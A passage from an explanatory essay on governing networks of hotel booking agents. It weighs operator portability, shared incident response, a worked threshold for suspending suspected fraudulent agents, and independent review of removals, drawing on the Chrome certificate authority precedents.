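Portability protects hotels from a bad operator and makes expelling that operator less disruptive, because its honest customers can go elsewhere. Taiwan's government sites needed months of preparation because they replaced certificates by hand. From March 2027, Google will require every authority on Chrome's list to support automatic issuing and renewal. An agent network could require the same from the start and encourage hotels to register with a second operator before they need one.

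Shared incident response could help many operators respond faster, especially if a report about one agent prompted them to look for the owner's other agents. ICANN's community is considering a similar duty for domain registrars. An early proposal, described in webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026), would make them investigate a reported customer's other domains as well as the one in the complaint.

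The demands for speed and fairness conflict when an operator has to act before it can hear both sides. Suppose a fake hotel's agent takes $500 a day from travellers, while an honest hotel loses $300 for each day of a wrongful suspension (illustrative figures). If *p* is the chance that a report is correct, immediate suspension does less harm on average when

*p* × $500 > (1 − *p*) × $300, or *p* > 37.5%.

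A report with decent evidence easily passes that threshold. But if a hold would cost an honest guesthouse $3,000 a day during the festival, the threshold rises to about 86%. A rival could also time a false report for that weekend. A reasonable rule would allow an immediate hold that ends after 24 hours unless a reviewer confirms it, with a quick appeal to someone outside the operator.

Portability and expulsion also conflict. If a swindler can change operators and leave its bad record behind, expulsion achieves little, so penalties have to follow the agent to its new operator. But if every operator automatically enforces every other operator's expulsions, one mistake can shut an honest hotel out of the whole network. Operators could instead share evidence and honor one another's short holds, but each make their own decisions about permanent expulsion. Swindlers would then look for the most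 lenient operator, so assistant makers would have to be willing to drop that operator from their lists.

An independent panel could review the assistant makers' decisions under published criteria and overrule them. It would be better for removals to take effect before the panel reviews them, because waiting would keep dangerous operators on the lists longer. Users could also be allowed to keep using a directory that their assistant's maker had dropped, as long as they understood who would bear the loss if a hotel listed there turned out to be fake. There is a precedent in Google's removal of the certificate authority Entrust from Chrome's list in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explained that users and companies could still choose to trust Entrust's certificates on their own machines.
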